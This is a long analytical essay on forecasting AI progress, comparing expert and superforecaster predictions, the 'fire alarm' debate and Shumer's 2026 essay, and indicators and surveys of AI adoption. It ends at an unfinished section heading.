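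| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80 percent time horizon on METR's tasks by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which that horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Year of artificial general intelligence (AGI), if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | – |
| Year in which AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

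The panel's definition of AGI is demanding. A system on sale must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The forecast dates assume that this happens, in which case the median expert gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Someone who held all of these views would put the overall chance of AGI at 50 percent only by the late 2050s.

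None of these questions has fully resolved, but the first has come close. The longest 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes, and this rise was most of the increase that experts and superforecasters expected by the end of December. Their medians implied a doubling time of about seven months, close to METR's trend since 2019. If the horizon instead doubled every 4.2 months from 1.5 hours in April, as the UK AI Security Institute's estimate for this measure implies, it would reach about six hours by the end of the year. Both groups seem to have given little weight to the faster recent trend.

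In a late 2025 survey, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four best earlier models had each solved one and together had solved three different ones. The forecast was clearly too low, but the jump represents only a few problems.

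The forecast for ForecastBench may be the next to prove too cautious. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on this benchmark. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) explains that parity here means a statistically indistinguishable performance. De Neufville works with a company that builds AI forecasters, so he has an interest in the result, but the result was similar in a separate competition on Metaculus. Ten professional forecasters there were ahead of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a margin well within chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

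Superforecasters expected this milestone sooner than the AI experts did, which reverses the pattern of the 2022 tournament. Forecasting is the subject superforecasters know best, so perhaps people see change earliest in their own work. But superforecasters also gave the earlier date for METR's 8-hour horizon, which is based mostly on software tasks. They may have become more optimistic about AI in general after underestimating it. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, they raised their average forecast of AI's importance in 2040 by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, while the experts raised theirs by 0.20. That left the superforecasters' average only slightly below the experts'.

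The panel's most quoted result comes from its first report, which described three scenarios for 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid progress) and stated that the average expert gave the rapid one a 23 percent chance. The pseudonymous writer titotal pointed out, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, that the survey had actually asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress.

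A person's answer to that question can be far from the probability they give to rapid progress. Suppose someone thinks that 90 percent of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and that 20 percent would choose it even if progress were not. If $p$ is the probability of rapid progress, the expected share of the panel is

$$0.9p + 0.2(1-p)$$

Someone who thinks rapid progress has a 23 percent chance should answer 36 percent, and someone who answers 23 percent must think the chance is only about 4 percent. Many respondents probably read the question as asking for a plain probability, and at least one later admitted doing so, but nobody can now tell which question each of them answered.

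The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its wording but defended the design on the grounds that people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. titotal accepts this advantage and suggests asking for both the direct probability and the share of the panel. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a forum post from November 2025, objects that respondents had to choose among the three scenarios and could not say that progress would fall short of all of them. But the question asked for the best match, so a world with less progress than the slow scenario would still count as slow. These objections concern one of the 18 questions and do not affect forecasts of benchmark scores.

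### Information, enthusiasm and caution

Better information explains some of the experts' advantage on AI. The best evidence is the Minerva episode, in which superforecasters raised their forecasts once they had more time and could see what others knew. But many researchers in the 2022 survey did not know about milestones that AI had already reached, and the order in which they expected milestones to be reached correlated at only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order. People who had followed the whole field closely should have predicted that order better. Information probably helped those who followed language models in particular much more than it helped machine-learning researchers in general.

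Enthusiasm would also have led to higher forecasts, and higher forecasts of AI progress turned out to be more accurate. The climate results fit this explanation, but the AI Digest survey does not, since its most enthusiastic respondents were no more accurate than the others. Forecasters also did not always underestimate AI. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that participants underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of relevant publications. A forecaster who was uniformly optimistic about AI would have done better than they did on benchmarks but worse on computing power and publications.

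Self-selection can make a group of forecasters look far-sighted even if most of their profession was not. Imagine 1,000 researchers, half of whom expect fast progress. If 40 percent of that half agree to give forecasts, but only 10 percent of the others do, 200 of the 250 participants will expect fast progress. If progress is then fast, 80 percent of the participants will have been right, compared with half of all the researchers. Steinhardt thought this kind of effect might partly explain why the experts did better in 2022 than he had expected from conversations with colleagues. He also thought that people take more care over a formal forecast with a small reward than over a remark in a hallway.

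The tournament's experts were an unusual group. About 42 percent had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Concern about advanced AI is common among effective altruists, so these meetups could have raised the experts' forecasts through shared beliefs. They could also have done so through shared information, since attendees tell each other about new results. The larger surveys of researchers are less likely to have such an unrepresentative sample. Grace and colleagues found that most of the groups they could compare responded at similar rates, though people's views may affect whether they respond in ways these comparisons miss.

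Superforecasters have learned to start from base rates, and most claims that a dramatic change is near turn out to be wrong. This habit served them well on the tournament's many questions about unlikely events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance to each of 20 possible breakthroughs and two of them happen. She is perfectly calibrated overall, but if both are in AI, she will look badly wrong about AI. Her mistake was to treat AI like the other fields despite evidence that it was moving faster. The tournament does not show whether the superforecasters missed that evidence or gave it too little weight.

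Among the tournament's participants, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so the long-run forecasts don't help identify who predicted more accurately.

### Evidence that would separate attention from enthusiasm

The present record consists largely of cases where AI advanced faster than expected, and these cannot distinguish an attentive forecaster from an enthusiast. Suppose AI reaches five of ten proposed milestones. An enthusiast gives all ten an 80 percent chance, while an attentive forecaster gives 80 percent to the five that AI reaches and 30 percent to the others. Both have a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.04 on the milestones that AI reached, but on the other five the enthusiast scores 0.64 and the attentive forecaster 0.09. Researchers therefore need to score forecasts on a list of AI questions fixed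 in advance, including those where progress turned out to be slow.

Researchers could test the role of information more directly by giving a randomly chosen half of a group of superforecasters a short briefing on the latest AI results, much as the seaweed trial gave farmers a table of their own results. If the briefed half moved towards the experts and became more accurate, their earlier forecasts had suffered from a lack of information. If they read the briefing and barely changed their forecasts, the difference would lie in how superforecasters and experts interpret evidence. Researchers could also ask AI experts about climate technology and climate experts about AI, to identify people who are optimistic only about their own field.

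The timing of forecasts can also help distinguish attention from enthusiasm. An enthusiast's forecasts are always high, whereas an attentive person's should rise before a major advance and fall when the early signs are poor. Seeing this difference requires collecting forecasts often and recording who already has access to unreleased models. Self-selection needs a different remedy, such as choosing researchers at random and paying them enough that nearly all take part.

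Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. This would supply many more scored forecasts. The questions should also cover revenue and use, where even the well-informed respondents to the AI Digest survey made large errors.

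## Telling early signs of a large change from false alarms

An enthusiast who expects every promising technology to transform the economy will never miss one that does, but she will be wrong about all the others. A sceptic who expects nothing to change will miss every real transformation. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, partly from work on radar, describes the trade-off between these errors. A radar operator who sees a faint mark on his screen must decide whether it is an aircraft. Reporting a real aircraft is a hit, ignoring one is a miss, and reporting one that isn't there is a false alarm.

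### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a forecaster follows 1,000 technologies, of which 10 will prove transformative. She scores each one on early signs such as investment and press coverage. The ordinary technologies score 50 on average and the transformative ones 71.2. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so the groups overlap. She raises the alarm for every technology that scores above a threshold.

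| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 305 | 3 |
| 62.8 | 8 | 2 | 99 | 7.5 |
| 70 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 22.5 | 20 |
| 80 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 1.3 | 59 |

A higher threshold for raising an alarm means fewer false alarms but more missed changes. To reduce both at once, a forecaster needs a measurement on which developments that lead to a large change overlap less with those that don't.

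With the threshold at 62.8, the test flags 80 percent of the transformative technologies and 10 percent of the rest. Only 8 of the 107 flagged technologies are transformative, because ordinary technologies outnumber transformative ones by 99 to 1. The base rate matters as much as the quality of the sign. If 50 of the 1,000 technologies were transformative, about 30 percent of those flagged by the same test would be transformative. Nobody knows the true base rate, partly because people disagree about which past technologies were transformative.

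The best threshold depends on what each error costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the change is real, $F$ the cost of acting on a false alarm and $M$ the loss from ignoring a real one. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$ and ignoring the sign has an expected cost of $pM$, so it is worth acting when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a $100,000 study would let a firm avoid a $5 million loss, the firm should pay for it whenever the probability of that loss is above 2 percent, and a single sign is enough. If the only useful response is to build a new factory that would waste $5 million after a false alarm, the probability has to be above 50 percent.

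### Several signs, or one sign several times

More signs help a great deal if they are independent, meaning that seeing one doesn't make another more likely, either among transformative technologies or among ordinary ones. Each sign in the example is eight times as common among transformative technologies, so each one multiplies the odds that a technology is transformative by eight. After two signs, 6.4 transformative technologies and 9.9 ordinary ones remain on average, so the probability that a remaining technology is transformative is 39 percent. After three, 5.1 and 1.0 remain, and the probability is 84 percent. By then the forecaster has dropped almost half of the transformative technologies, because they lacked at least one of the signs.

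Signs that reach the public in the same few weeks are rarely independent. Suppose each later sign has a 50 percent chance of repeating the first and is independent otherwise. Once the first sign has appeared, the probability of another is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the technology is transformative and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 if it isn't. Each extra sign multiplies the odds by only about 1.6. The table gives the probability that the technology is transformative.

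| Signs seen | All independent (%) | Half repeated (%) | All repeated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 39 | 12 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 84 | 18 | 7.5 |

The AI news of early 2026 shows how this happens. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reported that no other data on AI had caught the public's attention like METR's chart of time horizons. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* was about the same chart. Shumer (2026), the head of an AI company, cited METR's measurements too in *Something big is happening in AI*, a widely read essay warning that AI was about to disrupt most office work. He also mentioned that software companies had lost $1 trillion in market value in a week, but investors had access to the same charts and had heard about the same new models.

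Someone who came across all of this within a few weeks could easily have counted four signs, even though much of it depended on one set of tests. If METR's tasks exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work, every story based on them repeats that error.

It helps to ask whether one sign would still have appeared if another had been mistaken. Shumer described leaving an AI model alone for four hours and returning to a finished app. He would have had that experience even if METR's chart were wrong, so his account adds some evidence. But this is one person's account of his own work, and he sells AI products.

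### Pearl Harbor and weak signals

The idea that warnings are usually present but hard to pick out owes much to the historian Roberta Wohlstetter. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), she asked why Japan's attack in December 1941 surprised the United States, although American codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages and many officials expected war. She called the relevant evidence signals and the irrelevant or misleading evidence noise, and argued that the noise hid the signals. The noise included reports pointing to an attack in South-East Asia or on the Soviet Union, as well as earlier false alarms.

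On the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor, a radar station detected the approaching Japanese aircraft. The officer who took the report assumed that they were American bombers, which were on their way from California. His assumption was less careless than it looks in hindsight, because the bombers were expected and the radar had never before shown a large Japanese formation.

Wohlstetter's method makes it hard to say how good the signals were. She started from an attack that had happened and looked back for evidence of it, so she could find hits and misses but not false alarms. To judge a warning sign, we would also need to know how often similar messages appeared in months when nobody attacked. The historian David Kahn argued in 1991 that the intercepted messages contained no mention of an attack on Pearl Harbor. If he was right, the main problem was a lack of information, which better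 sorting would not have solved.

Igor Ansoff, who studied corporate strategy, examined this problem in firms in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975). The 1973 oil crisis had surprised many large companies, although forecasts of it were public and some of the surprised managers had them on their desks. Ansoff thought this happened because firms waited to plan their response until they had information precise enough to calculate costs and profits, and by then it was often too late to respond well.

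He proposed matching the response to the quality of the information. A firm with only a vague sense of threat can watch the area more closely. Once the source of the threat is clear, the firm can become more flexible, for example by finding a second supplier. It commits large sums only when it knows roughly what will happen and what to do about it.

This makes sense given the costs above, because a small response keeps $F$ low, which justifies acting at a low probability. In the example of the 1,000 technologies, a firm could pay for 107 studies after the first sign and build factories only for the few technologies that show three signs. But Ansoff's scheme doesn't identify which weak signals to watch, and a firm that looks for them everywhere will find many that don't lead to a large change. The scheme also works only if the change is gradual enough for the firm to complete each step in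 time.

### The hype cycle

The consulting firm Gartner's hype cycle, introduced in 1995, is a popular scheme for interpreting public excitement about a new technology. In it, expectations rise to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment" as early projects fail, and slowly recover as people learn what the technology is good for. If technologies reliably followed this path, an observer could discount the excitement at the peak and buy during the disappointment.

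Most breakthrough technologies don't seem to follow the hype cycle. *The Economist* estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth go through the whole sequence, from excitement to disappointment to wide use. Many spread without the disappointment. Of those that fall into the trough, it estimated that six in ten never recover, so disappointment with a technology is no sign that success will follow. The recovery rate is probably even lower for technologies in general, since technologies attract this much attention only if they looked promising to begin with.

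Gartner's charts are hard to use as evidence because technologies often disappear from them. For *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the investor Michael Mullany reviewed the yearly charts and found more than 50 technologies that had appeared only once. Smart dust, a proposed cloud of tiny wireless sensors, was on the 2018 chart but not the 2019 one. Gartner dropped big data after the 2014 chart, though its methods were in common use by 2015. In 2019, Gartner removed most of the technologies to make room for new ones, and explained that those it removed had not necessarily stopped being important.

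A technology can leave Gartner's hype cycle chart because it failed, because it succeeded or because Gartner changed its policy. Testing the hype cycle only on the technologies that stayed makes it look more reliable than it is. Gartner's analysts also place technologies on the curve largely by judgement, so their placements are difficult to prove wrong. The chart is a reasonable reminder that excitement often runs ahead of results, but it does little to show which technologies will recover.

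### Why there may be no fire alarm for AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, argued that there will never be a sign of advanced AI so clear that nobody could dispute it. Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could be catastrophic, was replying to people who thought it was too early to work on the problem and expected some later event to make it clear when to start.

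His argument rests on an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, published in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room and then let white smoke in through a vent in the wall. Some students were alone, some sat with two actors who had been told to ignore the smoke, and the rest were in groups of three ordinary participants.

| Who was in the room | Result |
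|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% reported the smoke |
| One student and two passive actors | 10% reported it |
| Three students | Someone reported it in 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

If three students had each been as likely to act as a student alone, and had decided independently, at least one would have reported the smoke in 98 percent of groups. Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish, so each tried to appear calm while checking how the others reacted, and saw that they appeared calm too. In his view, a fire alarm works because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He points out that smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are false.

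He gives several reasons why no event will do the same for AGI:

- Experts often see no sign of a breakthrough until it is very close. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one.
- The people with the best ideas determine when a breakthrough comes, and most researchers don't know what those people know.
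- Researchers judge the remaining difficulty by how hard their work is now. Work at the frontier always feels hard, although better tools may soon make the same task easy.
- Any milestone is open to dispute. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned partly that AI had improved and partly that chess required less intelligence than they had thought.

Wright and Fermi are hand-picked examples, and Yudkowsky accepts that people also said "fifty years" when it was true. His point is that experts say it whether the invention is near or far off. If an expert would say "fifty years" just as often two years before an invention as fifty years before it, the forecast provides no evidence about the date.

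He also asked a panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing that AI would certainly not do within two years. After a silence, only two answered. One named a score of 80 to 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that readers resolve by common sense. The best score at the time was 50 to 60 percent. Within months it had risen to about 70 percent, still below the threshold but much closer to it. The question seems a good test for anyone who is sure that a technology is far off, because it turns a vague opinion into a forecast that others can check.

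### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021) agrees that embarrassment makes people less cautious, but disputes that they need an alarm to overcome it. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants surrounded by passive actors stayed in their seats even though a real fire alarm was ringing. When people do leave, she thinks it is often because an authority has told them to, the noise is unbearable, or the alarm has woken them up.

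In her account, concern usually builds step by step. Somebody asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person goes to look, and the group becomes more worried or less. She gives the example of the ozone layer, which worried a few scientists before the US National Academy of Sciences published its 1976 report and bans followed. Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, also began with a few biologists. Some colleagues opposed them, but their concern led to the Asilomar conference on the risks.

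Grace also questions what the smoke experiment shows. The participants who stayed said they had taken the smoke for steam, vapour from the air conditioning, smog or, in two cases, a gas to make them answer truthfully. They didn't say they had been embarrassed. Latané and Darley preferred the explanation that people fail to see a danger when those around them are relaxed. It may be reasonable to take other people's calm as evidence, and the smoke was harmless. In an earlier study of theirs, people in company were slower to respond to an emergency even when the others couldn't see what they did, which fear of embarrassment doesn't easily explain.

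Her examples share a weakness with Wohlstetter's. Ozone and recombinant DNA are famous partly because people did act in time, and dangers that everyone ignored until too late would be a fairer test of the process. Gradual concern can also stall if nobody is willing to be second, as adoption can in Granovetter's threshold model. A reader commenting under *Beyond fire alarms*, the forum version of her essay, made the related objection that alarms may well be rare for most risks, but their absence is still harmful because no one has built a way for people to learn that others share their concern.

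### The public alarm of 2026

Shumer's essay had more than 55 million views within a day, according to the journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026) in *Matt Shumer's viral blog about AI's looming impact on knowledge workers*. Anyone who mentioned fast AI progress the next morning could assume that many colleagues had heard about it, which is a large part of what Yudkowsky thought would be missing.

Yet Shumer wrote that he had been giving friends a "polite, cocktail-party version" of his views because the honest one sounded as if he had lost his mind. He felt the embarrassment Yudkowsky described, even though he works in the industry and had little doubt about the danger. Shumer's essay also didn't lead to agreement. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, called it "weaponized hype" in an interview with Kahn, and other critics compared Shumer to Chicken Little. Readers learned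 that many people were worried and that many others thought the worry was foolish.

View counts are a poor measure of belief, because people also share essays to mock them. Shumer wrote mainly about jobs, while Yudkowsky worried about AI escaping human control. A person can accept that AI will take over much of accounting and still find Yudkowsky's concern embarrassing.

Technical milestones have so far done little to settle whether AGI is near. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists achievements that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including chess, Go, passing a Turing test and making art. AI has since managed them, but most people did not conclude that AGI was near. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that any single milestone would remain open to dispute.

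The way concern spread in 2026 looks more like Grace's account, in which individuals risk their reputations and make it easier for others to follow. She also expected opposing camps to form, with the members of each reassuring one another. But Yudkowsky had allowed that the signs might become so blatant near the end that people would feel free to say AGI was ten or fifteen years off, while others still disagreed. Growing alarm therefore fits both accounts. It counts against the view that people will stay silent until the end, but it is weak evidence about whether they will agree in time to act.

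### AI and February 2020

Shumer opened his essay by asking readers to remember February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus abroad and anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed odd. About three weeks later, life had changed around the world. He thought AI had reached the same early stage. PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data* reports that Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, had already made the comparison in September 2025.

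In both cases people were slow to accept a trend they could have extrapolated. *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* describes how many people still dismissed the virus as "overblown" in March 2020, so anyone who wanted to respond in time had to risk looking foolish. That same month, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *On “armchair epidemiology”* (2020) that being too afraid to warn friends was worse than being embarrassed. However, people also dismiss false alarms as overblown, so the fact that they dismiss a warning is no reason to believe it.

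In January 2020, Li, Guan and colleagues estimated in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, from the first 425 confirmed cases of the virus in Wuhan, that each patient infected about 2.2 others and that cases doubled every 7.4 days. These early data were informative because epidemiologists already understood why such growth occurs and knew that it would continue until people changed their behaviour or enough of them became immune. They could also forecast the next week's cases and check the forecast a week later.

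Even so, growth in one city was not enough to show that the virus would spread widely. SARS, a related virus, had also spread alarmingly in 2003 and then stopped after about 8,000 known cases. By the end of February 2020 the evidence was much better, because the new virus was spreading within South Korea, Iran and Italy. Different health systems had detected those outbreaks, so a mistake in one country's figures could not explain them all. Italy was also a good leading indicator for places the virus reached later, because the virus was the same and people in those places were about as vulnerable as Italians.

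AI differs on each of these points. No comparable mechanism explains why time horizons grow. A time horizon also measures success on test tasks, whereas a case of Covid was itself part of the harm. Pedro Pavón adds in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that the virus spread regardless of human institutions, while AI has to pass through markets, regulation, liability rules and firms' purchasing decisions.

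COVID also spread much faster than AI is improving. At the rate measured in Wuhan, cases grew about sevenfold in three weeks. If METR's 80 percent time horizon doubles every 4.2 months, it grows by about 12 percent in three weeks. AI does arrive in jumps, and Shumer was reacting to two new models released on the same day. But he expected disruption to other professions within one to five years, or perhaps sooner, which leaves far more time to watch and adjust than people had in March 2020.

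The most important question is whether programming is an early sign of what will happen in other professions, as Italy was for other countries. Shumer argued that lawyers, accountants and doctors would soon experience what programmers just had. Kahn replied that software is unusually easy to automate because a computer can check it. Bad code fails to run or fails its tests, and developers can use those results to train better models. There is no such test for a legal argument or a treatment plan. Large firms also have old systems and strict rules that a programmer at a start-up can avoid.

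Kahn supports this with GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks outside programming. Human experts agreed with each other's judgements of the work 71 percent of the time, and the automated grader agreed with them 66 percent. He infers that automatic checking might be wrong a third of the time. That overstates the problem, since people disagree almost as often, and many of the disagreements may be over work of nearly equal quality. His broader point still seems right. Progress in programming is some evidence about other office work, but much weaker evidence than Italy provided about New York.

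John Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, objects to the comparison because almost anyone could catch the virus, while AI will affect people very unevenly. A surgeon may notice little more than cheaper booking software for some time. Coogan also points out that infections followed an S-curve and levelled off, but knowing this would not have reassured anybody in February 2020, when the ceiling was billions of infections away. A forecaster who expects AI to level off also needs to estimate when that will happen.

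Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right*, worry more about the effect of comparing AI to Covid than about the comparison's accuracy. Mentioning a disease that killed millions evokes fear, and they argue that even the reactions to Covid were badly calibrated. They work with the Abundance Institute and want fewer restrictions on AI, so they have a stake in a calmer public, much as Shumer has a stake in more people using AI.

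Their concern applies less to Shumer's own recommendations, which were to build up savings, be careful with new debt and spend an hour a day trying AI tools on real work. These steps could make sense even for someone who thinks he is probably wrong, because they do little harm if he is. Giving up a law degree because of his essay would be a much greater loss if he is wrong, and would require much better evidence than one programmer's experience and a chart of software tasks.

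## Indicators of how fast AI is spreading

Adoption data can show whether other professions are following programming, and some measures change well before others. Researchers write papers and companies file patents before executives mention a technology to investors. Firms then advertise for people who can work with it. Employees try it, their firms begin to pay for it, and both use it for more of their work. Output and employment usually change last, if at all.

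This order is only a tendency, and AI has already departed from it. Anyone could try ChatGPT for free from November 2022, so many employees were using a chatbot before their employers had decided anything about it. Employment may also change early, because a firm that expects AI to do some of its work can stop hiring before its output changes.

### Tracing technologies through text

In *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024) measured part of this sequence for 1,286 technologies. They began with about three million American patents filed between 1976 and 2014 and listed every two-word phrase, such as "cloud computing", that occurred at least twice in a single patent. They then removed phrases already in use before 1970 and kept those whose patents had received enough citations. This cut 17 million phrases to 36,563.

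Many of the remaining phrases, such as "greenhouse gases" and "performance metrics", did not name technologies, so the researchers looked up each phrase in Wikipedia. They kept a phrase if its entry had sections typical of a technology, such as "applications", and none typical of a problem or a management idea, such as "symptoms" or "strategy". When assistants checked 700 entries by hand, they agreed with this filter 73 percent of the time.

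The researchers then dated each technology from its patents. Its "emergence year" is the first year when it had at least 100 patents, weighted by citations, and after which patenting grew by at least 10 percent a year for five years. By this rule, the smartphone emerged in 2001 and the self-driving car in 2007.

Finally, they searched for the phrases in 321,373 earnings calls, in which listed companies discuss their results with investors, and in about 200 million online job advertisements. About 51 million advertisements from 2010 to 2019 mentioned at least one of the technologies, and 491,252 mentioned machine learning. The researchers ignored the first and last 50 words of each advertisement, where employers tend to describe themselves. In a sample of 1,000, 91 percent of the remaining mentions were about work the new employee would do.

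Jobs involving a new technology spread slowly. In the year the technology emerges, about 57 percent of these jobs require a college degree, and that share falls by only about a quarter of a percentage point a year. The jobs also start out concentrated in a few cities. Their geographic concentration falls by 18.5 percent in the first ten years, and at that pace they would take 54 years to spread evenly across the country. Jobs that involve using a technology disperse more than twice as fast as those that involve developing or producing it.

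The 54-year figure is not a reliable forecast of how long AI will take to spread, because it extends a straight line far beyond the ten years of advertisements it is based on. Kalyani and colleagues get 82 years for the most widely discussed technologies when they compare older technologies with newer ones instead of following each over time. The 54 years also measure the time until jobs are evenly spread, which could come long after most firms have adopted a technology.

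### Whether patents move first

An earlier version of the study, *The diffusion of disruptive technologies* (Bloom, Hassan and colleagues, 2021), dated the take-off of 29 technologies in both patents and earnings calls. The table shows six of them.

| Technology | Take-off in patents | Take-off in earnings calls | Lead of patents (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning and AI | 2005 | 2015 | 10 |
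| Self-driving cars | 2012 | 2014 | 2 |
| Hybrid and electric cars | 2006 | 2007 | 1 |
| Mobile payment | 2007 | 2007 | 0 |
| Cloud computing | 2011 | 2008 | −3 |
| Smart devices | 2010 | 2005 | −5 |

For 13 of the 29 technologies, mentions on calls had already taken off when the transcripts began in 2002. Among the other 16, patents took off first for ten, call mentions took off first for four, and both took off in the same year for two. Patents led by a median of only a year and a half, ranging from 13 years ahead to five years behind. A forecaster who saw patents accelerate would have had little idea when executives would start talking about the technology.

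The dates also depend on the rule for when a technology takes off. In this version, it takes off in earnings calls when it reaches a tenth of its highest share, but in patents only when it reaches half, which makes patents look later. The rule in the 2024 version puts the emergence of machine learning in the early 1990s, which would make the lead over earnings calls more than twenty years instead of ten.

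Mentions of a technology in job advertisements and earnings calls seem to rise and fall at about the same time. The yearly share of advertisements that mention a technology has a correlation of 0.81 with the share of firms that mention it in calls. This correlation makes both measures more credible, but a rise in both should not count as two independent signs that the technology is spreading.

### Four tests for an indicator

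An indicator can move early and still be of little use. It is worth checking that:

- it gives enough warning after we subtract the time needed to collect and publish it;
- it predicted the outcome in a backtest that included technologies that failed;
- its definition stayed the same over the period;
- it does not merely reflect excitement about AI or the interests of the company that reports it.

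Patents give little early warning. The emergence year depends on growth over the following five years, and Kalyani and colleagues smooth each year's figure by averaging it with those for the two years before and the two years after. Their rule therefore requires data for seven years after the emergence year, so it could not have dated the smartphone's emergence to 2001 until 2008, a year after the first iPhone went on sale.

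The text data can't be used for a full backtest either, because Bloom and colleagues kept only phrases whose use in earnings calls had grown at least tenfold from 2002 to its peak. The data therefore omit technologies that produced many patents but then failed to spread, so nobody can use them to calculate how often a surge of patents is a false alarm.

Tracking a technology by how often it is mentioned is difficult because the meaning and use of words change. Employers stop naming a technology once it is ordinary, so a fall in mentions can mean that it has become widespread. Mentions of touchscreens in earnings calls, for example, rose and then fell as the screens became common. A phrase can also refer to something other than the intended technology, as when "automated car" turned out to refer mostly to car washes.

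Earnings calls are the indicator most exposed to hype, since an executive can please investors by mentioning AI without spending anything on it. Job advertisements are somewhat better evidence, because a firm that hires someone has to pay a salary.

### Four adoption rates for late 2025

Surveys collect direct reports of AI use, but their results differ widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three American surveys from November and December 2025.

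| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (Census Bureau) | Businesses of all sizes | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 18 |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Workers who use generative AI for work | 41 |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior leaders of firms | Workers whose firm uses language models | 54 |
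| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior leaders of firms | Workers whose firm uses any AI | 78 |

Part of the gap arises because one survey counts firms and another counts workers. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of American firms but employ only 27 percent of workers. Firms with at least 250 employees make up less than 1 percent of firms but employ 56 percent of workers, and they use AI the most. Counting workers therefore gives large firms much more weight.

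Allen thinks that such differences in samples and units are probably the main reason for the gap. But in the Census data, weighting firms by employment seems to explain only 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18 and 78 percent. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses the same Census survey, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by employment.

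The rest of the difference must come from who answers and what they count as AI use. Senior leaders may know more about their firm than the people who fill in the Census form, about one in ten of whom answer "do not know". Leaders may also feel pressure to report that their firm uses AI. The Census Bureau originally worded its question to capture substantial use, and some respondents may still not count an employee who occasionally asks a chatbot to improve an email.

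The survey of individuals also suggests that the Census survey misses some use of generative AI. In the survey of individuals, 41 percent of workers use generative AI, but only 32 percent of workers are at firms that the Census survey counts as users. If the two surveys covered the same workers, at least 9 in every 100 would be using generative AI at a firm that the Census does not count. The surveys don't cover exactly the same workers, so this comparison is rough.

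A selected sample can produce a much larger gap. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on 2,473 business owners who had completed a Goldman Sachs training programme. In Census data from about the same time, 21 to 24 percent of firms with fewer than 50 employees used AI. People who sign up for business training are probably more likely than other owners to try new tools, so the 86 percent figure is weak evidence about small firms in general.

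The Census survey is the best source for the share of firms using AI, and the survey of individuals is the best source for the share of workers. A forecaster interested in growth can follow one survey over time and ignore the differences in level, but trends can also differ between surveys. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, updated in November 2026, compares three surveys of generative AI use at work. Use is rising towards 50 percent in two of them and falling in the third.

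### A question that changed twice

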